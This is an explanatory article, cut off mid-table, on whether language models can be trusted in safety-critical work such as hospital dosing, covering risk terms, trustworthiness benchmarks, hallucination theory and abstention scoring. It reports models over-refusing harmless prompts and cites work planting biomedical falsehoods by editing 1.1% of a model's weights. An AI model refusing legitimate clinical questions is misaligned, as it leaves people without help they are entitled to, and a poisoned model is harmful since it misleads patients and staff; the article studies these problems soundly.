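# Judging whether large language models and their data can be trusted in safety-critical use

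## What has to be trusted when a language model is used where errors can injure people?

A large language model (LLM), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to follow instructions. Hospitals, courts and armed forces have begun to use LLMs to answer questions, write records and advise staff. Some of this work is what engineers call *safety-critical*, meaning that a failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. In older safety-critical uses, such as pacemakers, aircraft cockpits and the control rooms of nuclear power plants, a device does a narrow job and its makers can write down in advance what counts as doing it correctly. An LLM accepts almost any typed question, so nobody can list the right answers beforehand, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as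 its right ones.

### How developers build a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a language model into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet and filter it, for instance to remove duplicates and harmful material. In *pre-training*, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the model's *weights*, which are the strengths of its internal connections. This process takes weeks or months, covers billions or trillions of examples, and produces a base model that has absorbed a great deal of information but is awkward to use.

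*Post-training* turns the base model into something that answers questions. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, and also train it with human feedback. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for using that feedback. People compare the model's outputs, developers use the comparisons to train a scoring function that approximates what people value, and further training pushes the model towards outputs that score highly. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, developers can reward correct answers directly.

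A model's weights hold only what it learned before training stopped. To keep it current without repeating pre-training, developers use *retrieval*. Software searches an outside collection of recent facts, such as a hospital's list of approved drugs and doses, and passes the relevant pages to the model along with the question. A reader can then compare the answer with its source, but the answer may still differ from the source, and the source may be wrong.

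People use a language model as one part of a larger product. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 dosing questions a day at a hospital and gets 2% of them wrong. It would give 20 wrong answers a day, or about 7,300 a year.

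Safety engineers have settled terms for describing how serious such an error is. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, and *risk* as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the hospital, the harm is an injured patient. The hazard is a condition of the system, which can display a wrong dose in the same format and the same confident wording as a right one.

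The probability of harm depends on more than the error rate. ISO/IEC break it down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers about doses a day and 2% are wrong. If one wrong answer in ten would be dangerous to act on, and staff catch nine in ten of those, then 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 dangerous doses reach a patient each day, or one every five days. If the staff are tired and catch only half, the figure rises to one a day, although the assistant's error rate is still 2%. Severity has to be judged separately, because a slightly low dose of a mild painkiller and a tenfold overdose of insulin each count as one wrong answer.

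The same guide defines *safety* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system still carries some risk. What is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. Whether one dangerous dose every five days is acceptable depends partly on how often staff make such mistakes without the assistant, which testing the model cannot measure. The guide also requires people who write standards to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which results from predictable human behaviour. For example, if the assistant covers only adult doses, someone will eventually ask it about a child's dose.

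Trust is an attitude that a person holds, while *trustworthiness* is a property of the system. *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) defines trustworthiness as being reliable, dependable and deserving of trust, to which in practice one has to add "for a stated use". People can easily trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, use the term *over-reliance* for cases in which people fail to correct a mistaken recommendation from an AI system. If nurses praise a dosing assistant in a staff survey, that is evidence that they trust it, but the results would look much the same whether the assistant was wrong 2% or 5% of the time.

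### Four objects of judgement

A wrong dose can enter at several points, and a check at one of them may miss an error at another.

The *training data* may contain dosing advice that a regulator has since withdrawn. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers disclose little about their training data and do so inconsistently, so outsiders can seldom check the data.

The *documents supplied at the time of use* are easier to inspect, since the hospital usually chooses them, but they also go out of date. If the assistant repeats a superseded page, its answer has *groundedness*, meaning support in the documents it was given, but lacks *factuality*, meaning agreement with the facts. An answer can also be factual without being grounded, as when it gives a correct dose but cites a page that never mentions the drug.

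Those two properties belong to the output, which is what most published testing examines. But a patient can be harmed even when the output has both. Suppose a nurse weighs a child at 44 pounds and types 44 into a box that expects kilograms. The assistant correctly calculates the dose for a 44-kilogram patient, and the child, who weighs 20 kilograms, receives more than twice the right amount. Finding that fault requires examining the whole system, including its screens, its checks and the people who use it.

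### Where "veracity" comes from

Writers on data quality often use the term *veracity*, which came to LLMs from big data. Douglas Laney had described big data by three Vs: volume, velocity and variety. IBM added veracity in 2012 because, according to *Big Data Analytics = Machine Learning + Cloud Computing* (2016), its clients were having problems with the quality and sources of their data. Microsoft had its own list, in which veracity meant the trustworthiness of data sources. IBM gave the word nearly opposite meanings, using it for uncertainty in data in some documents and for truthfulness and correctness in another.

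*Veracity Roadmap* (Lukoianova and Rubin, 2014) splits the veracity of text into objectivity, truthfulness and credibility. It proposes an index that averages the measured levels of their opposites (subjectivity, deception and implausibility). The index suits social media posts but works poorly in a hospital, where a withdrawn dosing table would score well because it is impersonal, free of deception and plausible.

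The next studies turned to rumours and fake news. In *Veracity assessment of online data* (2020), García Lozano, Brynielsson and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on automatic checking of online material and found no generally agreed definition of veracity. *TRUCE* (2025), a proposal for secure exchange of health data, reports that there is still none.

Some researchers now apply the word "veracity" to the model itself. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) studied 16 open models using classifiers that read a model's internal signals and sort statements into true, false or neither. Common methods of this type did not find a reliable signal for truth that carried over to new material, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model. The signals for truth and falsehood were not simple opposites, and there was a distinct third signal for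 "neither". Checking what a model has retained takes different tools from checking the state of a hospital's files. A workable definition for data is that they have veracity in so far as they are true, current, complete and of known origin. The withdrawn dosing table fails because it is no longer current.

### The dimensions of trustworthiness

People who test LLMs usually break trustworthiness into dimensions and measure each one separately. The choice of dimensions varies, but six recur.

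| Dimension | What it usually covers | A question for the dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Accurate information, facts and results | Is the dose right? |
| Robustness | Steady performance on noisy, unusual or hostile input | Does a misspelt drug name change the answer? |
| Fairness | No unjustified differences between groups of people | Are answers as accurate for older patients as for younger ones? |
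| Privacy | No exposure of personal data | Can a user extract another patient's record? |
| Transparency | People can see how the system works and where an answer came from | Can a pharmacist trace the dose to a source? |
| Safety | Refusal of harmful requests, no toxic output | Will it help someone poison a patient? |

In a 2023 survey, Huang and colleagues sorted the known problems with large language models into inherent issues (such as factual errors), deliberate attacks, and unintended bugs, then examined which methods from conventional software might help. *Verification* checks a system against its design specification, and *validation* checks that it meets the user's operational needs. The survey grouped the available techniques into four categories: evaluation and the search for failures, verification, monitoring during use, and regulation and ethical use. It found that methods for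 analysing a network's weights directly do not scale to models of this size, and that passing a test once proves little because the same question can produce different answers when asked twice. Most research had looked for weaknesses, and much less had sought systematic ways to show their absence.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method, took over much of the field. *DecodingTrust* (2023) scored models from eight perspectives. GPT-4 came first on three, all forms of robustness, while Llama 2 came first on four, including privacy and fairness. Which model was most trustworthy therefore depended on the concern. *TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) set out eight principles, the six in the table plus machine ethics and accountability, and tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. Its benchmark covered only six of the principles. It left out transparency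 and accountability, which a hospital would badly want after an accident.

*TrustLLM* found that some models treated harmless prompts as harmful and declined to answer. The models it tested are now outdated, but this result is still relevant. For example, a doctor treating a paracetamol overdose might ask a dosing assistant what amount is lethal. A refusal might raise the assistant's score on a crude safety test, but it would leave the patient worse off.

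### Why good scores do not settle the matter

Part of the trouble is that "safety" has more than one meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Aljohani, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition under which a safe model does not answer questions that could harm patients or healthcare providers. This definition concerns only what a model refuses to answer. An assistant that refused every malicious request could still give a nurse the wrong insulin dose, and under this scheme the mistake would count against its truthfulness rather than its safety. Safety in the engineer's sense involves all six rows of the table.

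An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests in each of two categories, sexual content and violent extremism. Because people make these requests at very different rates, the expected frequency of harmful output differs by a factor of about ten. Weighting by frequency corrects for this, but not for differences in severity. If the dosing assistant's 2% error rate comes from a test with equal numbers of questions on every drug, and its mistakes cluster on insulin, a diabetes ward will see an error rate far above 2%. Errors can be narrower still. Aljohani and colleagues cite work in which changing 1.1% of a model's weights planted lasting biomedical falsehoods while the model still performed well overall.

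Safety benchmark scores are less reliable than they look. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that the choice of grading method changed the safety estimates more than the choice of test questions did, and that models in the middle of the ranking changed places. If a hospital uses these scores to choose between two mid-ranked models, the difference it sees may come from the grading method rather than the models.

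The system that was tested may also differ from the one staff use. Evaluators commonly send questions to a model through a programming interface, while staff use a finished product with its own user interface and perhaps web search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that the means of access and the availability of search both change a model's output in ways that a single accuracy figure does not capture. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice.

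Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, found that most models they benchmarked earned fairly high trustworthiness scores, but cautioned that a high score does not make a model trustworthy in all contexts. Buyers can still use the scores to rule out some models. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that organisations may come to treat scores as the justification for deployment. It calls for supplementing or replacing benchmarks with a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the dosing assistant, that argument would have to cover the drug list, the box that expects a weight in kilograms and the nurse at the end of a night shift, as well as the model.

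## Why do language models state falsehoods?

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed explanation. *Nature* published it in April 2026, and an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, appeared as a preprint in September 2025. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The paper uses *hallucination* to mean a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. For example, when the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none answered that it didn't know.

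One explanation is that pre-training produces a model that generates some falsehoods even if everything in its training data is true, and that later stages of training don't remove this tendency because developers compare models using tests that reward guessing.

### From judging statements to writing them

Judging whether a given statement is true is easier than writing a true one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pre-trained model that is bad at judging must also be bad at writing true statements.

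Take all the plausible texts on some subject and split them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. A language model gives every text a probability, which is how likely the model is to generate it. Anyone can therefore use the model as a classifier, by labelling a text "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E| (one divided by the number of errors) and "error" if it is not. Now test this classifier on a mixture in which half the items are true texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The share of items it mislabels is its misclassification rate. Theorem 1 in the paper states:

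error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false text. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many more possible errors than valid texts. The last term, δ (delta), measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts that the classifier labels "valid" and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

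The factor of 2 comes from the classifier's mistakes. If it labels a false text "valid", the model generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate. The classifier labels a valid text "error" when the model gives it low probability. If δ is small, the model still generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest must be false.

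Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

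The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real data contain some, and the authors expect these to raise the error rate. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is also informative only when δ is small. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but if its training data gave actual dates, its δ would be close to 1 and the lower bound would be zero or negative.

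Pre-training tends to make δ small because it rewards a model for giving high probability to real text. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts it rates most likely, scaling that probability down would improve its score, and training makes that kind of adjustment. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after post-training. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, co-author Vempala (2025) points out that post-training reduced both hallucination and calibration. The theorem therefore describes base models and sets no minimum error rate for the finished product that a hospital would buy.

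### Facts that appear only once

Language models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, or get a country's capital wrong, because the training data repeat it many times. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a pre-trained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

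The errors in the proof fall on facts the model never saw, not on facts it saw once, which it could memorise. If the model never saw a person's birthday, for example, it can only guess or abstain. The share of facts seen once is used to estimate how common unseen facts are, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a hospital pharmacy logs 1,000 enquiries, and 200 of them concern a drug that appears in the log only once. The chance that the next enquiry concerns a drug missing from the log is then about 20%.

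The full statement, Theorem 3, contains correction terms that the 20% example leaves out. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ once-seen share − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With N at one million examples and δ at zero, a once-seen share of 20% guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 8%. With 100 million examples, this lower bound rises to about 18%. The paper also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the once-seen share, so nobody can raise the lower bound much.

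The result applies to a simplified setting in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others, and there is only one way to write it. Drug doses do not fit these assumptions, because similar drugs often have similar doses and many documents repeat the same figures. Counting the drugs mentioned only once in the training data therefore would not give a reliable estimate of a dosing assistant's error rate. The result is more useful for deciding where to concentrate testing, such as on rarely used drugs and protocols that only one hospital follows.

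In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple language models that predict each word from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often facts were repeated. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose only about half as much as the once-seen share, but miscalibration rose too, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from that share. They also fine-tuned larger models and found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%. This support is not fully independent, because the journal lists the paper's reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of two people who proved the theorem.

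The result about facts seen only once in training doesn't explain every hallucination. Chatbots have often invented academic references, although most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training could in principle remove these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess can only help. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, is graded out of ten, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

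Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly, answered 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, answered 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − L(1 − p), which is greater than zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should answer when p is above this threshold, which is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. If a hospital judged a wrong dose to be 99 times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold would be 99%.

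Penalties of this kind are old, and some school examinations use them. The paper proposes an *open rubric*, which states the penalty in the question so that the model can take it into account. It recommends that existing benchmarks adopt this rubric, and argues that specialised hallucination tests will have little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a simple proof, which is hard to dispute, that guessing raises a model's accuracy score. Its claim that hallucinations persist because of such scores is harder to establish, since the paper does not compare models trained under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini is also a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA.

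### The experiment with four models

A February 2026 experiment tested the open rubric on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With this safeguard, the model answers the question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know".

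| Model | Correct, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The percentages come from runs in which the question mentioned no scoring rule. The wrong-answer figures are each model's accuracy minus its score under a one-point penalty, so they may be off by a point. The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty, the check improved every model's score.

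The check also improved scores when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but this was partly because of the experiment's design. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so a different check had the model pick the better of its two answers.

The results at higher penalties matter more for safety-critical use. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A model that answered only when its chance of being right exceeded the threshold would score above zero on average. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

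### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the open rubric in November 2026 on 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

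Because the models might have been unable to tell how likely they were to be right, Moon gave them that probability and asked whether to answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Instead of letting the model decide whether to answer, Moon also tried a separate program that estimated the chance that each answer was right and withheld those below a threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the program let through 46%, 17% and 4% of the answers, and 71%, 82% and 89% of those were right. It worked less well on unfamiliar material. When Moon tuned it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 75%, it did worse than abstaining on every question.

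These results do not apply directly to the largest models, which did respond to the penalty in the *Nature* experiment. Even with the added line, raising the threshold had little effect on eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 99% sure" may make an assistant more cautious without making it 99% reliable, so a hospital would need to measure how often the answers it does give are right.

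### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with a different argument. It treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure a computer can carry out, that turns each question into an answer. It treats the truth as another such function, which gives the one correct answer to each question. Models count as hallucinating if they get at least one question wrong however much training they receive.

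Their proof uses a *diagonal argument*, Georg Cantor's technique for comparing the sizes of infinite sets. It numbers all the models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that number, every model fails infinitely often. The argument also works for a list containing a single model, so for any computable model there is some truth that it fails to reproduce.

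The proof is valid, but it defines the truth specifically so that the model gets it wrong. It doesn't show that the facts about drug doses, or any other real subject, have that form. A model can also fail infinitely often and still fail rarely. There are infinitely many square numbers, for instance, but only 1,000 among the first million whole numbers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) take this intermediate position in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and deny that the inevitability result explains the hallucinations seen in practice.

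Kalai and colleagues reply in the preprint that a model without hallucinations is easy to build. It could look up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and output "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page published alongside the preprint, also states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

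The disagreement is largely about how to define hallucination. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct answer to each question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as valid. That no model answers every question correctly and that a model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining some questions can both be true.

Declining to answer makes a model less useful, though. The preprint cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to produce the full range of valid output. A dosing assistant that answered only questions already in its database would not invent answers, but the pharmacy could get the same answers from the database directly.

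*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes Xu and colleagues' proof to mean that models need outside help, such as retrieval and human review. Retrieval may well reduce errors, but the proof still applies to a model that uses it, because a model combined with a search program and a fixed set of documents is still a computable function.

### Other causes

The once-seen result does not cover several causes of error. Models can repeat false statements from their training data, although post-training removes some common misconceptions. They can also repeat statements that used to be true, such as withdrawn dosing advice. An outdated dose may appear thousands of times in the training data while its replacement does not appear at all, so the model might well give the old figure with high confidence.

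Other errors come from how a model represents text. The preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 every time. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Some questions, such as how to decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, would take any computer too long to answer, so the only sensible reply is "I don't know".

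Unfamiliar questions also cause errors. The preprint gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a variation that may be rare in training data. In long conversations, one false statement can lead to more, because a model generates each reply from everything that came before, including its own mistakes. The preprint lists this "snowballing" among the causes identified in earlier research. If an assistant misreads a patient's weight early in a conversation, it may base every later dose on the wrong figure.

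The wording of a user's question can also lead a model into error. If the people who compare answers for post-training tend to prefer those that agree with them, training will favour agreement over accuracy. A nurse who asks "The dose is 50 milligrams, isn't it?" may get a different answer from one who asks "What is the dose?" A test that uses only neutral questions would miss this problem.

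## How is hallucination measured, and why do the figures disagree?

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a hallucination rate of about 1%, 65% or 81%, depending on the test. The 1% figure, which is for the GPT-5 family, comes from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers on well-documented topics. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports 65%, based on checking the sources that the model cited in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports 81% on short, difficult questions. All three figures can be right, because the tests use different questions, count different things as hallucinations and divide by different totals. Most of the tests also rely on a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output and makes mistakes too.

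### Short questions with one answer

The simplest tests use questions with a single, undisputed answer, and a judge model compares each response with the stored answer. SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 questions on which GPT-5-mini abstained so often, works this way. Grading is easy, but SimpleQA no longer separates the best models when they can search the web. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1%. About 3% of the questions are thought to be faulty, which may account for more than half of the remaining 4.9%.

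Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed AA-Omniscience to be harder. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones, and tested the set on models from many laboratories to keep it difficult. Models answer without web search, and their instructions state that abstaining is better than answering wrongly.

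The judge model sorts each answer into one of four categories. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

AA-Omniscience excludes questions that models found easy, so its scores don't show how often a model errs on ordinary questions. A model that gets 12% of the benchmark's questions wrong might get far fewer wrong when nurses ask about common drugs, and perhaps about as many when they ask about rare ones.

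Some other tests ask about things that don't exist, so the right response is to abstain. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared questions of this kind with questions about obscure real things. Models tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and research papers, but guessed more often about obscure real ones. They suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, which gives the model a chance of guessing correctly. A hospital that tested its assistant only with made-up drug names could therefore overestimate its caution.

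### What the percentage is a percentage of

AA-Omniscience produces three figures for each model. If c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, then:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model can have a high rate while giving few wrong answers.

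These figures can be far apart even for a single model. Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" reasoning setting, leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1 (2026), with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, which leaves 9 that the model declined or answered only partially. Its hallucination rate, derived here as the share of wrong answers among the 21 questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57%, though rounding in the published scores means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Of the 91 questions it answered fully, it got about 13% wrong. This last figure is closest to what a nurse would experience, since someone reading an answer already knows that the model didn't decline.

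Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) has the lowest hallucination rate on the same leaderboard, at 4%, so it gives at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. Its net score is outside the top three, and third place is 64, so its accuracy can't be much above 65%. If it answered half the questions correctly, it would get 2 wrong and decline or partially answer the other 48. On that assumption, Carbon would be the better choice wherever a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good, which is surely true of insulin doses.

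The scores from the first version of the test show that the choice of denominator can change a ranking. In this table, accuracy and two of the hallucination rates come from Jackson and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from their published figures.

| Model (2025) | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions (derived) | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of full answers (derived) |
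|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49% (derived) | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate and the fewest wrong answers, because it often declined to answer. When it answered, it was wrong more than half the time, about as often as GPT-5. A small model can get a very low rate by answering hardly anything it is unsure of. MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the first version, at 1%.

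The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the right answers to the 9 questions in 100 that it declined or answered partially, and still got the same 12 wrong. Its accuracy would rise to 88% and its net score to 76, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, because the denominator would contain only wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's widely quoted Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The test's contribution to the model's index score would therefore fall from about 10.0 points to 8.8.

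Journalists have sometimes misread the rate. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of total answers. Under the actual definition, the model got about 40% of questions wrong. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* correctly explains that Gemini 3 Flash's 91% rate does not mean that 91% of its answers are wrong.

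### How scores have changed since 2025

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the first version of the test. That score is the fairest one to compare with 4.8, although Artificial Analysis had changed the judge model by then.

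The current best score of 67 comes from version 1.1, a revised set of 3,000 questions introduced in October 2026. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It warns that scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the high score.

Claude Fable 5.2's entry is also labeled "Default Fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that safeguards on the earlier Claude Fable 5 diverted some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. On one test of AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for diverted tasks. If Fable 5.2 works the same way, its score measures a combination of models. Customers would also use a combination, but the proportions could differ in a hospital, where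 staff ask about poisons and overdoses more often than most people do.

### Long answers, checked one claim at a time

A useful reply about a drug contains several statements, such as the dose, how often to give it and when to reduce it. To grade replies like this, researchers split them into single claims and check each one. FActScore, a method from 2023, did this with biographies and measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. SAFE, released with LongFact, used a model that wrote up to five Google queries for each claim, read the results and decided whether they supported it.

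SAFE reads only the short extracts on a search results page. Fan and colleagues point out that it can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table halfway down a document, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous. SAFE works well for facts found in encyclopedias, and models also make the fewest mistakes on these facts, which helps to explain the figure of about 1% on LongFact.

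The HalluHard benchmark uses harder subjects and follows the citations. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers concern papers cited only 5 to 30 times. The medical questions come from guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England.

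Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question and then two follow-up questions from a second language model, which plays the user and reads the conversation before asking each one. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled five claims from each reply, which gives up to 1,500 claims per subject for each model. The judge searches for the cited source, opens web pages and PDFs in full, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It counts the claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. In one example, a model cited SimpleQA, a real paper, for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

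The judge assesses programming replies differently because they seldom cite anything. It looks for commands that install nonexistent software, imports of nonexistent packages and calls to nonexistent functions. Any one of these makes the whole reply count as a hallucination.

### What HalluHard found

Web search changed the hallucination rates of the two strongest models in the February 2026 results as follows:

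| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
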